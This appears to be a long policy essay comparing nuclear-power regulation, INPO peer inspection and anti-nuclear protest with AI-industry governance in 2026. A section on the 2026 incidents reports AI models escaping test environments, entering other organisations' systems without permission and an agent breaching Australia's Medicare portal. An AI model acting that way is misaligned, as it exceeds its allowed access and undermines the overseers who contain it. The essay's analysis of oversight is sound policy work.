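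President Carter appointed a twelve-person commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It could subpoena witnesses, and it reported in seven months. The commission concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone. But it blamed the operators less than the utility's poor training, the confusing control room, and the assumption, shared by the industry and the NRC, that reactors were already safe enough. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention to small leaks, which are more likely and develop more slowly.

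The most damning finding concerned an earlier accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open there, and the operators had also turned down the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at low power and somebody spotted the leak in about twenty minutes, so the accident did no serious harm. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, warned colleagues in writing that operators elsewhere might make the same mistake and needed new instructions. The company had not sent those instructions to Three Mile Island when the valve there stuck open, thirteen months after the warning.

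Kemeny's commission wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept five commissioners but gave their chairman more authority. Kemeny's group could not agree on whether to recommend a moratorium on new plants, but they agreed that the industry should set and police its own standards in addition to obeying the government's.

The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year and then ordered a long list of changes to equipment, training and emergency planning. It also expanded its use of resident inspectors, who are government employees with an office at the plant and the right to go anywhere in it at any hour. The programme had begun in 1977, but Three Mile Island had no resident inspector when the accident happened. Every plant soon got at least one. The agency moves inspectors to another site after a few years so that they do not grow too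 close to the people they inspect.

### Inspection by peers

The utilities had their own reasons to act. The owner of Three Mile Island came close to bankruptcy, and every other nuclear utility faced new rules, a frozen licensing process and a more hostile public because of an accident at a plant it had never run. In the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022), the NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock, says the industry first asked the public to trust its experts, then its statistics, and after 1979 tried to earn trust by complying with the rules and running its plants well.

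In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and he recruited heavily from the nuclear navy, where officers were used to tough inspections. Every American utility with a reactor joined. INPO is an example of peer regulation, in which an industry funds and staffs the body that inspects its firms.

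About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team includes people on loan from other utilities, who know what a well-run control room looks like and are hard to fool. They watch operators and maintenance crews work, compare what they see with INPO's standards, and report to the plant's managers and the utility's chief executive. INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and near misses and circulates the lessons to every member, which nobody had done with the warning from Davis-Besse.

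INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 study of INPO, describes an annual meeting where INPO's president showed the chief executives the latest grades with each company's name attached. A poor grade embarrassed a chief executive in front of colleagues who knew that his plant might cause the next accident and that they would suffer for it. The grades also create a financial incentive, because the mutual company that insures utilities against damage and the cost of replacement power requires them to belong to INPO and considers the grades when setting premiums.

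The public could not see the grades, however. INPO argued that plant staff would speak less freely if their words might appear in a newspaper. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold INPO reports in its possession because the institute had supplied them voluntarily. People living near a badly graded plant therefore had no way to learn its grade. INPO answered to the utilities, not to voters, so it gave the industry more control over its members without giving society any.

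Critics also feared that the NRC would lean on INPO and do less itself. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, takes its title from an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had buckled to industry pressure. It also quotes a commissioner who in 1985 accused the agency's majority of "open hostility" to its regulatory mission. Some of this criticism was justified. The NRC relied on INPO to accredit training programmes instead of issuing binding training rules, until a federal court held in 1990 that Congress had required them.

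### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a plant on the same river as Three Mile Island, was a test of what INPO could do about a member that ignored it. The Philadelphia Electric Company ran the plant's two reactors. In one evaluation INPO identified 431 shortfalls, 141 of them involving staff performance, according to Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA), a local campaign group that has collected documents on the case. INPO's president, Zack Pate, warned the utility that its poor radiation controls might let contamination spread beyond the site. He added that nothing would change until the utility's leaders personally admitted the need for change.

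The plant carried on as before because INPO had no power to close it. The NRC did, and it closed the plant on March 31, 1987. Although the NRC had its own inspectors there, it acted after a tip that operators were sleeping on duty. TMIA reports that the operators had also played video games and fought with rubber bands and balls of paper.

Even the shutdown did not change the utility's management at once. When INPO visited in October 1987, it found little sign that anyone was holding senior managers accountable. TMIA's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* quotes Pate calling the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". In Rees's account, INPO then bypassed the executives and went directly to the company's directors. The chairman and the president left in early 1988, and the reactors restarted the following year.

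INPO understood the problem at Peach Bottom well before the NRC acted on it, but the company's directors could tolerate a bad grade for years. Two idle reactors were harder to accept indefinitely, and the company needed the NRC's approval to restart them. Peer pressure gave the government better information and pushed the company to do more than the minimum, but it worked on this reluctant member only after the NRC had shut the plant.

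### How much safer the plants became

American power reactors improved greatly after 1979, and none has melted down since. In 1980 the average reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because something had gone wrong, but by the late 1990s this happened less than once a year. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. Over the same period, the radiation dose to a typical plant's workforce fell by more than four-fifths.

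It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. Every utility joined, so there are no plants outside the scheme for comparison. The NRC imposed its new requirements and put inspectors on site in the same years. Later, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and large companies bought up plants that small utilities had run poorly. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these changes raised the output of the affected reactors by about 10%. The lack of another meltdown is also weaker evidence than it seems, because meltdowns were rare before 1979 too.

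Rees conducted more than a hundred interviews and concluded that INPO had transformed the industry. Insiders have reasons to praise a system they built, but the timing supports their account, since many of the everyday failures INPO inspected for were already becoming less frequent in the 1980s. INPO probably deserves a large share of the credit for better routine operation and much less for protection against rare disasters. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the neglected warning, discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the water. Neither INPO's visiting teams nor the NRC's resident inspectors had noticed the damage.

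### The White House accord

AI companies have now promised something that looks like the beginnings of INPO. On September 29, 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The title sounds more dramatic than the content because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

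*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. A separate internal team should check that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and a committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems they reveal. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

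At first the accord had no dates. In early October, Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported the creation of the White House task force on superintelligence, which has since agreed some dates with the companies. By December 31, each company is to hire an outside auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held its first board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

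The accord also does not settle who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or accept a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, so stricter qualifications would help her business, but her point is still correct.

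INPO's grades put pressure on utilities because one organisation applied the same standards to every plant and showed the results to everybody's peers. Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards. Even an honest audit done this way would not let Google's directors see how Google compared with Anthropic, so no company's leaders would have to face their peers with the worst score. The six signatories also do not include Microsoft and Amazon, which build large models of their own, whereas INPO had every utility from the start.

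The accord also has no equivalent of the NRC's shutdown order. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, stay optimistic and "police yourselves". Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, asks who could make a company stop if an auditor found a dangerous capability and the company disagreed. The accord gives nobody that power. It does allow that governments may eventually turn the measures into law, which would make the audits much more useful.

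### Assessors inside the companies

Two companies have gone further than the accord requires by admitting embedded assessors, outside examiners who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from the evaluation group METR would have this access. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions.

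OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which examines an agreed part of the company's work. They can publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential information first and can ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements are better than INPO's in one respect, because the assessors write for the public, which INPO never did. But even narrow rights to redact can matter a great deal. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers speed up. Anthropic may have been right about that, but readers still had to take METR's word for the most important part of the argument.

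The comparison with bank examiners and resident inspectors also makes the companies look somewhat more accountable than they are. A bank cannot ask its examiner to leave, and a utility that locked out an NRC inspector would risk its licence. Embedded assessors are there at a company's invitation, which it could decline to renew. They can report a danger, as Pate did at Peach Bottom, but they need someone else to act on it. The obvious remedy is for Congress to give such assessors a legal right to be there and a regulator to report to. That would also make it harder for a company to give the next contract to the most lenient assessor.

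### Have the 2026 incidents been a Three Mile Island?

One clause of the accord calls for companies to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino traces it to disclosures by three of the six signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown software flaw in the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a cybersecurity experiment. Meta had also disclosed an incident.

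The most serious case for an outside government was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident unacceptable.

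AI companies and the government have responded quickly to these events. In early August the leading companies met officials at the White House and came away with a voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) covered the framework alongside news of further agent hacks. The accord followed in September and the task force in October. By comparison, INPO was set up nine months after the 1979 accident.

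Yet the incidents lack much of what made Three Mile Island so effective. That accident unfolded in one place over several days, while television crews filmed outside and families packed their cars. Most of the AI incidents were over before anyone outside the companies heard of them, and the public has learned about them mainly from the companies' accounts. Kemeny's commission could compel testimony from the utility, the manufacturer and the regulator, and it uncovered the ignored warning about the valve. A company reporting on its own incident is less likely to find that its management was at fault.

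A better comparison may be the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, which did little damage and showed almost exactly how a later, worse accident would unfold. Babcock & Wilcox had an accurate, specific warning in its files, but it didn't reach the people who needed it. The AI industry has done better, since competitors and governments can read about many of its failures and prepare, though they may not do so.

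### Rivals and hostages

INPO had an advantage that AI companies lack. In 1979 a utility in Pennsylvania did not compete with one in Georgia. Each had its own territory and a state commission that set its prices, so its engineers could explain how to prevent a pump failure, or help inspect another utility's control room, without losing the company any customers. OpenAI would be very unlikely to let Google's engineers spend two weeks watching its researchers. Antitrust law also makes some forms of cooperation between rivals risky, as a lawsuit over talk of slowing AI has already shown.

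Competition alone need not ruin the model. INPO survived the opening of electricity markets in the 1990s, when some of its members began competing to sell power. But its members could share maintenance practices without revealing how to build a better product, since electricity is the same whether or not the plant is safe. In AI, evidence about how a model was trained, what it can do and how fast the company is improving it helps an assessor judge the danger, but it would also help a rival catch up. Anthropic gave this concern about rivals as the reason for its redactions.

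The usual reply is that a disaster at one company would hurt them all. Rees took his title from this idea. Bhardwaj applies it to AI in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, arguing that the companies should regulate themselves before an accident destroys their credibility. He has a point, because if an AI agent shut down a city's water supply, voters would probably not care much which company had trained it, and Congress would write rules for the whole industry.

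But Bhardwaj also describes AI companies as hostages of each other in a way that nuclear utilities were not. If one company pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel that they have to follow, whereas a careless utility gave its neighbours a reason to inspect it. A smaller accident at one company might even benefit its rivals, if customers moved to them. The companies share an interest in avoiding disaster, but each also gains by letting the others pay for caution, and the prospect of future embarrassment may not outweigh a lead worth billions of dollars today.

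Foreign competitors make this harder, though nuclear operators did manage to cooperate across borders. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which sends teams of peers to plants around the world, much as INPO does in the United States. They could do so partly because their reactors were not competing with each other, whereas American and Chinese AI companies are competing, and their governments treat the competition as a matter of national security.

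Governments could strengthen the shared interest by making it financial, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactor owners. A similar compensation fund for AI companies would give each company a stake in its rivals' safety and a reason to demand comparable audits. Companies that have promised only to hire their own auditors are unlikely to create such a fund unless the law requires it.

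## How voters and protesters stopped nuclear power

In several countries, farmers, voters and state legislators with no role in the nuclear industry blocked reactors entirely. Few of them knew much about engineering. Each group succeeded by finding a veto point, a stage at which a court, council, state or electorate can stop a project.

### An occupied building site

On the morning of February 18, 1975, about 300 people walked onto a reactor construction site in Wyhl, a village in the wine country of south-western Germany, close to the French border. A utility had just started building there, and within an hour the protesters had stopped every machine. Stephen Milder writes on the Environment & Society Portal that most of them were middle-aged farmers and winegrowers. Police cleared the site two days later, but a crowd of more than 20,000 soon took it back, and protesters camped there for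 months.

People along the upper Rhine had already been demonstrating against reactors since 1971, and the previous autumn some of them had occupied the site of a planned lead-processing plant across the river in France. They had also formed an alliance that officials found hard to dismiss, in which conservative winegrowers who feared for their grapes worked with scientists from nearby Freiburg who could argue about reactor design.

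Hans Filbinger, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, warned that without the Wyhl nuclear plant the first lights would go out by the end of the decade, according to *Generating post-modernity* (2021), a history of the French and West German anti-nuclear movements. The authorities still suspended the construction licence in March 1975. The protesters left in 1976, after the government promised not to restart work until the courts had ruled, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. The following year an administrative court barred construction because of design flaws, and its stated reasons did not include public opposition.

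The utility eventually won when Germany's highest administrative court dismissed all the lawsuits in December 1985, the historian Philipp Gassert writes in *Kernenergie akzeptabel für die Bevölkerung machen*. But by then the utility no longer wanted the plant, and Filbinger's successor did not want the fight. There had been no electricity shortage without the plant. The occupation and the lawsuits had delayed the project for ten years, long enough that the case for building it no longer held.

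Gassert also explains why a few villages could do this. The federal government promoted nuclear power, but the states handled licensing and the courts often made the final decision. National polls in the 1970s showed that more people supported nuclear power than opposed it, with many undecided, and opposition rose sharply only around the planned sites. The protesters at Wyhl did not need a national majority because they only had to hold up one licence. Activists who tried to repeat the occupation at Brokdorf and Grohnde, in northern Germany, met police who had learned from Wyhl. The protests turned into violent clashes, and the utilities finished both plants.

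### A finished plant and a close vote

Austria's first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, was complete by 1978 and needed only permission to start. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky supported it strongly but could not persuade the opposition People's Party to share responsibility for the decision in parliament, so he called a referendum. He hinted that he might resign if he lost. According to the House of Austrian History's *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, this led People's Party members to campaign especially hard against the plant.

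On November 5, 1978, 1,576,839 people voted to start the reactor and 1,606,308 voted against, according to Zwentendorf's *The year 1978*. The plant lost by 50.47% to 49.53%, on a turnout of 64%. Some of those who voted against probably cared more about removing Kreisky than stopping a reactor, and with a margin of only 29,469 votes, they may have decided the result. Kreisky stayed in office and won a larger majority the next year.

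Parliament banned nuclear power that December. The owners kept the plant in working order for years in case politicians changed their minds, and agreed to liquidate the company in 1985. Zwentendorf's *After the referendum* puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion. The dissenting justices in the Fermi case had doubted that a regulator could easily refuse to let a finished plant operate, but Austrian voters did so by a narrow margin.

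### A law about nuclear waste

In 1976 Californians voted about two to one against Proposition 15, which would have severely restricted nuclear power. But the legislature had passed some milder laws shortly before the vote, and one of them was enough to stop new reactors. It forbids the state's energy commission to certify a new nuclear plant until the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to permanently dispose of high-level waste.

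Two utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. In 1983 the Supreme Court agreed with that principle but upheld California's law anyway, because Congress had left states their traditional power to decide whether they needed a power plant and whether it was worth the cost. California said its purpose was economic. If spent fuel had nowhere to go, reactors might have to shut down, and the cost of electricity would become unpredictable. The justices declined to look for a hidden motive and held that Congress had allowed states to let nuclear power "be slowed or even stopped for economic reasons".

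Such a law deters companies long before they apply for permission. The court noted that a nuclear plant took 12 to 14 years to plan, and that one of the two utilities had spent at least $10 million before filing its first notice. Few companies would risk that much when permission might well be refused. The United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from power reactors, and no utility has started building a new reactor in California since.

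### Italy votes twice

Italians can force a national vote on repealing a law by collecting 500,000 signatures, but the result counts only if more than half the electorate takes part. They used this procedure in November 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster. About 65% of voters turned out and about 80% of them took the anti-nuclear side, according to the Environment & Society Portal. One question concerned payments to towns that accepted power plants, and another concerned the government's power to overrule towns that refused them. None of the questions required closing Italy's four reactors, but the government had shut them all by 1990.

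A later Italian government planned new reactors, and opponents forced another vote in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident. World Nuclear News' *Italy says no* (2011) reports that 94.05% of those who voted on the nuclear question rejected new reactors. Turnout was 54.79%, not far above the threshold for a valid result. The same ballot asked about water privatisation and government ministers' immunity from prosecution, which probably attracted people who would not have turned out for the nuclear question alone.

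That refusal is now weakening. *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (Zampano, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Italian Senate voted 81 to 51 for a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power. The law authorises no reactors but gives the government a year to write rules on licensing, safety and waste. The government wants nuclear power partly to supply the electricity that data centers will need. Although its voters refused reactors at home, Italy has become one of Europe's largest consumers of power from its neighbours' nuclear plants.

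### Where refusal failed

France's protest movement was as determined as West Germany's but, unlike West Germany's, failed to stop nuclear power. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a study of nuclear power by Jeffrey Heninger, recounts that the government announced its huge reactor-building programme after the 1973 oil crisis without public or parliamentary debate. Reactors now supply around 70% of the country's electricity. The state owned the utility, and no regional government had its own licensing process. Even the Communist Party, which opponents of a Gaullist government might normally have supported, had helped design the nuclear programme and defended it. In 1977 tens of thousands of people marched on the reactor site at Creys-Malville, where a police grenade killed a protester, but construction continued. Protesters did stop a plant at Plogoff in Brittany, but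 only after François Mitterrand, who had promised to cancel it, won the presidency in 1981.

Sweden held a referendum in March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island. All three options on the ballot would eventually end nuclear power. The option that narrowly won, with 39% of the vote, allowed utilities to finish the reactors they were building and phase out all reactors later, as jobs and the economy permitted. Parliament set a 2010 deadline for the phase-out. Sweden went from six working reactors to twelve by 1985, and six still run today. Of the six that closed, the government shut the two at Barsebäck, just across the water from Copenhagen, and the owners shut the other four mainly because they no longer made money.

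Austrians voted on whether to switch on one plant, and the result took effect immediately. Swedes voted for a distant goal in an advisory referendum, so each government could leave the difficult steps to its successors. This difference may matter to people campaigning for a pause in AI, because a promise to stop at some future level of danger looks much more like the Swedish vote than the Austrian one.

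### How much was protest?

Protesters often take credit for stopping reactors that would have failed anyway. American utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, largely because of high interest rates and weak demand. California's law banned new reactors when few companies still wanted to build them, although it helped stop at least one project, a desert plant called Sundesert. In Italy, accidents abroad did much to turn voters against nuclear power. But Austrians voted against it before Three Mile Island or Chernobyl, so a famous accident is not always necessary.

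In 2023, Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in AI protests, estimated how much protests raised the chance of several outcomes. His estimate for Germany's phase-out of nuclear power after 2011 was 10 to 30 percentage points. If the phase-out would have had a 50% chance without protests, that means protests raised it to between 60% and 80%. He estimated 30 to 60 points for the cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment in reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, and 1 to 15 points for Sweden's decision in the 1960s not to build nuclear weapons.

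These are informed guesses. Harrison says he spent only a few hours on each case, and he wrongly stated that Italy had never introduced nuclear power. His original method exaggerated the effect of protests by treating each outcome as certain once they had taken place, and he changed the definition after a reader pointed this out. He also looked for technologies that societies had restrained, and someone who started with a list of protests would find many more failures. Still, his range for Germany seems reasonable. The Green Party grew out of the protests of the 1970s, and by 2011 it was strong enough to threaten Chancellor Angela Merkel's party in state elections. Without that threat, Fukushima might have led only to a safety review.

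Heninger concludes more broadly that technological development is not inevitable, because political decisions can determine whether a country uses a technology. Contrasts between countries support him. France and West Germany had similar engineers, similar worries about oil and, in places, the same protesters, but very different institutions. His claim that the American slowdown was mostly due to increasingly strict rules is harder to accept, because rules explain only part of the rise in costs.

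Protest seems to have worked mainly by causing delay. A utility that borrows heavily to build a plant pays interest for every month it waits, and a forecast that justifies the plant today may turn out to be wrong in five years. Protesters rarely won where the economics stayed strong and the state kept paying, as in France.

### The people who died from the alternative

The strongest argument against these refusals is that they killed people. A country that closes a reactor has to get the electricity elsewhere, and for most of the past fifty years that often meant burning coal. Austria built a coal-fired power station at Dürnrohr, a few kilometres from Zwentendorf, to replace the plant its voters had rejected.

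The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha studied Germany, which shut about half its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. They used hourly data on power plants to estimate how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports filled most of the gap. As Heninger summarises their results, the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year. The closures also added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage. In return, Germany gained about $0.2 billion a year from producing less nuclear waste and avoiding the risk of accidents.

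The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, and estimates of eventual cancer deaths range from none to a few hundred. The evacuation killed many more people than the radiation did. Even counting those deaths, a year or two of replacing German reactors with coal may have killed as many people as the accident that prompted the closures.

For the United States, Heninger uses estimates of 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 3 from natural gas and 0.03 from nuclear power. A fifth of American electricity is about 800 terawatt-hours a year, so generating it from coal would cause 800 × 25 = 20,000 deaths a year and generating it from nuclear power about 24. The difference is an upper bound on the lives reactors would save. Coal produced only about a fifth of American electricity by 2022, so saving that many would mean replacing every coal plant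 in the country. The death rates also come from European research on older plants, many of them dirtier than American plants are now. If the reactors replaced gas, they would save closer to 2,000 lives a year.

Opponents of nuclear power reply that coal plants caused the deaths, and that Germany could have closed those first. The coalition that first legislated the nuclear phase-out also subsidised wind and solar power, and Germany now burns less than half as much coal for electricity as it did in 2010. This is a good defence of the German Greens' wider record but a weak defence of the closures, because Germany could have cut coal use even faster if it had kept its reactors running.

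They also say that an average hides the disaster people fear. A bad accident can empty a region for decades, and the Japanese government has put the cost of Fukushima at around $200 billion. But a rough calculation suggests that the risk of such an accident did not justify the closures. Avoiding a $200 billion accident would justify the $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage only if the closed reactors had about a 1.7% chance of such an accident each year, or one every 60 years. By 2011 the world had seen two accidents on that scale in roughly 14,500 years of combined reactor operation. At that rate, the eight reactors that Germany closed first would have one about every 900 years. This calculation leaves out deaths from air pollution, which make the closures look even worse.

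The protesters' best defense is that people may refuse a risk that someone else wants to impose on them, even if experts consider it small. The winegrowers at Wyhl objected to officials' high-handedness as well as to radiation. But nobody asked the people downwind of the coal plants for their consent either, and some of them lived in other countries.

A halt to AI could have hidden victims of the same kind, such as patients who would have lived if AI had helped researchers find a treatment sooner. Their number is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows what AI will discover or when. The harm a halt would prevent is just as uncertain, and might be far larger than that of any reactor accident. The German case is still a warning to campaigners to work out what will replace a technology before they shut it down.

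### Data centers as the new building sites

Americans who oppose some aspect of AI have mostly targeted data centers, which are large, visible and need local permission. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. Most of the projects in the first count were only delayed.

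Some of these victories did not last. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data center called Project Blue. The developer pursued the project outside the city limits instead, with a cooling system that would use less water. In Michigan the board of Saline Township refused to rezone farmland for another data center. The developer sued, the township settled within weeks, and OpenAI and Oracle announced they would use the site.

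Maine came closest to a statewide refusal. In April 2026 its legislature passed a moratorium until November 2027 on data centers that use 20 megawatts or more, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She said that she supported a pause in principle but that the bill should have exempted a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, where many residents wanted the jobs. The legislature failed to override her, which shows that veto points can protect a technology as well as stop it.

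States have a solid legal basis for such laws. Like California in 1976, they can point to electricity prices, water and land use, which they have long regulated. President Trump's order of December 2025, which sought a single national standard for AI, listed data center infrastructure among the matters on which Congress should mostly leave state laws in place. Much as with reactors, the federal government claims authority over the technology while states keep some control over the buildings.

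Members of Congress have also proposed a national moratorium on new data centers. The Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday’s nuclear power opposition*, an opinion piece, objects that a moratorium would do nothing to stop China and compares it to America giving up its lead in nuclear power. The point about China is serious. The piece is less convincing when it blames foreign influence for the opposition. It cites a network of about 200,000 fake accounts but says that only 200 of them were assigned to slow American AI. Residents of Tucson, which is in a desert, had reason to worry about water without any foreign influence.

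### Marches, polls and a proposed ban

Protests aimed at AI itself have been small. In September 2025, activists held hunger strikes outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, and in February 2026 a few hundred people marched through London's technology district. By contrast, about 150,000 people demonstrated against nuclear power in Bonn in October 1979.

*Where is the AI safety movement?*, a 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, argued that movements need a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a story to tell, money and a political opening. It said that people were enjoying their chatbots too much to be angry, and that nothing had yet happened that could trigger a movement as Chernobyl did. The rogue agents of 2026 have since caused some alarming events, though none has caused a death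 that was filmed.

The article also describes two protests that succeeded without a building site to target. Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023 for limits on how studios could use AI, and Google gave up a Pentagon contract after its employees objected. In both cases, the employers could not easily do without the workers who protested. The same is true of the few thousand researchers who build frontier models, at least until AI can do most of their work, so their refusal to work might matter more than a large march.

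The public is more worried about AI than the size of the marches suggests. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, most American adults said AI is developing too fast. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% wanted the government to keep safety rules for AI even if that slowed development. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults and found that 64% thought nobody should develop it until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. A campaign group's poll deserves some caution, but the other two found similar concern.

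These majorities have no obvious way to act on their views. The United States has no national referendum, and a person who tells a pollster that AI should slow down may still choose a senator for other reasons. By contrast, most West Germans in 1975 did not oppose nuclear power, but the minority who did could challenge a plant's licence.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to supply the missing veto. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee the field. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the definitions would cover existing products. Austria's 1978 ban on nuclear power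 avoided this problem because it is easy to tell whether a power station uses nuclear fission. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This would be easier to defend but still hard to define, because AI already writes much of the leading companies' code.

The bill has not become law and seems unlikely to pass soon. But it would apply at the right stage, to the development of a model rather than to one of the many buildings that might house it.

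### Why a reactor site is the stronger veto point

A power plant has to be within reach of the people who use its electricity. When villagers at Wyhl blocked a reactor, the utility could look for another site, but only in a crowded region where residents had followed the news of the protest. A company that loses a data center site can train its model in Texas or Abu Dhabi and still sell it to customers in Tucson. Once the model is trained, the company can copy the weights to any suitable data center. When Italy imported nuclear power, it at least avoided the danger of having reactors on its own soil, but refusing a data center does not make a town any safer from a dangerous model.

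This also weakens the protesters' case in court and at council meetings. People near a reactor face more danger from it than people far away, which gives them a particular reason to object and a right to be heard. People near a data center also have particular complaints, but these are about noise, water or their electricity bills. A developer can resolve them by building its own power supply or changing the cooling system, without making the model any safer.

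Delay also hurts AI companies less than it hurt reactor builders. A reactor took more than a decade to plan and build, so losing a few years could ruin the project. An AI company can build a data center in a year or two and spread its work over many sites. Better training methods also let developers get more from the chips they already have.

Even so, the companies are short of computing power, and suitable sites with enough electricity are scarce. If many states refused at once, building would become slower and more expensive, and some projects would go abroad, where the American government would have less control over them. States could also copy California's method and allow no new large data centers until someone solves a specific problem, such as who will pay for the extra power lines. That might give them bargaining power in Washington.

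The ten-year delay at Wyhl was long enough for the forecasts to prove wrong, and nobody had to do much more. AI is unlikely to become unprofitable while its opponents wait, so a year gained by blocking data centers would matter mainly if Congress used it to pass a licensing law covering every company's models, wherever they were trained.

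## How the public and experts judge risk

Most nuclear engineers in the early 1970s thought opponents of reactors exaggerated the danger, but they could not prove it. Brookhaven's 1957 estimate described how bad an accident could be but gave no useful figure for how likely one was. Nobody could work out the likelihood from past disasters either, because no American power reactor of the standard water-cooled type had melted down.

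In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed to calculate the chance of a major accident from the chances that individual components would fail. There was no history of reactor meltdowns to calculate from, but components such as pumps and valves failed often enough to leave records.

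About 60 people worked on the project over three years. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), acknowledges that some AEC officials hoped the project would prove that reactors were safe. The NRC, the AEC's successor, published the results in October 1975.

### Multiplying the chances of failure

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram, which are still the basis of probabilistic risk assessment. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. Each path leads to an outcome, from a safe shutdown to a large release of radiation. Fault trees are used to calculate the probabilities for those branches. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces its possible causes, down to a jammed valve or an operator's mistake.

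As an invented example, suppose a reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a burst pipe each year. It has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the fuel alone, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000. The yearly chance that a pipe bursts and the fuel goes uncooled is then 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million.

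Now suppose that both pumps draw water through the same strainer, and that debris from the burst pipe clogs it 1 time in 500. The chance that cooling fails after a burst becomes about 1/500 + 1/10,000 = 21/10,000. The yearly chance of uncooled fuel is then about 1 in 480,000, or 21 times the first answer. Adding a third pump would lower the first answer by a factor of 100 but would hardly change the true risk.

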